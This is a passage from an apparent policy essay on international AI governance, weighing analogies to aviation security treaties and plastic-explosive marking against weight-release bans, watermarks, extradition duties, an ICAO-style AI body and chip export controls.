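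A model's country of origin also matters. Raschka put the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models. An American ban on releasing weights would not have affected the best downloadable model overall, because it was not American. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not letting foreigners use them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the government would prohibit exports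 of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. The draft would therefore restrict transfers that the government can still prevent, but not the sharing of weights that are already published.

Another reason Gomes opposes relying on restrictions is that many countries can't afford to train their own advanced models. Downloadable models let them adapt AI to local needs without depending on a foreign provider. If governments cut off that supply, users may turn to unofficial copies and less visible providers. Losing downloadable models would hurt lawful users much more than adding a detection agent to explosives does. This is a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against testing the few most capable models before release.

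### Watermarks and provenance marks

Developers can watermark AI-generated text, images or sound with a pattern that people don't notice but software can recognise. A provenance mark is a record attached to a file that shows how the file was made. Gomes writes that such marks help people trace content to its source but can't prevent misuse.

Watermarks in AI output are more like the identification taggants that Congress considered for gunpowder than the detection agents in plastic explosives. An online platform could use a watermark to label a fake video before it spreads, which is closer to detection. But no checkpoint covers everything people do with a model's output, and a watermark in a set of instructions would not make the resulting attack easier to stop.

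Like a taggant, a watermark may identify the product but not the person using it, unless the provider keeps customer records. There may be no customer records for a downloaded model, and the user controls the software that would add the watermark. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person made the content, just as the absence of a detection agent doesn't prove that a bag contains no explosives.

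### Pursuing the attackers

The duty to extradite or prosecute applies whatever tools the attacker uses. A person who used an AI system to take control of an airliner from the ground would already commit an offence under the Beijing Protocol. Outside aviation, the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires a state that refuses extradition on certain grounds to submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks. Governments could extend such duties to serious AI-enabled attacks without first agreeing on how to regulate models.

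The duty would work less well if investigators could not identify the attacker. A hijacker is on the aircraft, but someone who attacks a computer network may be in another country and may leave no physical evidence. Even with physical evidence, the Lockerbie investigators needed almost three years to identify and charge suspects. Records kept by AI and cloud companies could help identify attackers, which is one advantage of closed models over downloadable ones.

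The duty to extradite or prosecute suspects can do little when a government is protecting the attacker or ordered the attack, as Libya's offer to investigate its own officials showed. The duty would also be of limited use if an AI system caused harm that nobody intended, because the aviation treaties mostly punish deliberate acts. Safety rules for developers would be more relevant to unintended harm.

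### Would an ICAO for AI work?

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in 2023, drawing partly on ICAO. It would certify that countries regulate AI properly, instead of certifying individual companies. Other governments could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. ICAO lacks such a penalty, but the United States imposes a similar one when it restricts flights from airports that fail its inspections.

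Other proposals follow the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal to combine an international AI agency with a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to use chip registries, licences and limits built into hardware to halt training above a set amount of compute.

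Which precedent fits better depends on the rule. ICAO's method could suit standards for testing models or protecting weights from theft, because those standards will need frequent revision and checks on whether governments supervise companies. But audits like ICAO's would be too weak for a ban on very large training runs, because one hidden project could defeat the ban's purpose.

An AI body would have fewer places to inspect than ICAO, since most large clusters of AI chips are in the United States and China, but those countries are also the best able to refuse an inspection. ICAO benefits because airlines need permission to land abroad, whereas a developer can publish weights worldwide without asking any foreign government.

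Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue that aviation differs from advanced AI because it has historical data and known ways of failing, while advanced AI may fail in ways nobody has foreseen. They are right about accidents, but attacks on aviation are less predictable. Airlines introduced bag matching without knowing how many bombings it would prevent. An AI body could similarly start with reasonable precautions, though it would have less evidence for choosing them.

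### Objections to the comparison

Debates about AI more often use nuclear weapons as a precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from them. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, comes largely from private companies and is changing quickly. Most of these objections also apply to plastic explosives.

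Hatz replies that a precedent from a different technology can still supply concepts, help identify policies that won't work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study precedents, but not to copy them. The deadlines for old explosives, for example, are useful mainly because they show what governments can't do with published weights.

A more specific objection is that the American chip controls are meant to limit what a rival state can do. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) reports that Washington has cited possible Chinese military uses to explain the controls. Armies use plastic explosives too, and the 1991 convention made generous allowances for their stocks, but marking explosives helped every government find terrorists' bombs without giving any army an advantage.

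China therefore has little reason to help enforce the controls. It has denounced the measures now in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China is also racing to replace American chips, whereas no producer of plastic explosives was in a comparable race in 1991. Crawford cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, where Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that American permission to sell H200s does not appear to have changed China's plans to make its own chips.

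Hatz describes a closer precedent for this rivalry, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A shared rule on AI would probably have to restrict both countries, or concentrate on criminals and terrorists whom both fear. There is some basis for such a rule, since according to AsiaOne the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents in September 2026. China's draft controls are also partly meant to prevent the use of AI to create malicious software, according to the same report.

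Falling costs weaken the analogy further. A kilogram of plastic explosive does much the same damage as it did in 1991, but the same chips can do more each year as software improves. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. However, the biggest savings have been in running existing models, and training the most advanced ones still requires large clusters. Chip controls may therefore delay new dangerous capabilities, but they will do little to contain those that already exist.

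Technical controls depend less than criminal law on knowing who carried out an attack. Governments could require identity checks for cloud customers even when the attacker is unknown, just as they agreed to mark explosives before anyone was charged with the Lockerbie bombing.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack could bring rivals together quickly, as they say the September 11 attacks did. The aviation record supports this only in part, because ICAO changed its security standards within months of September 11, but new treaties took years. After an AI-enabled attack, governments could quickly require customer checks and perhaps location checks, because the methods are nearly ready. Meters inside chips would still be years away.
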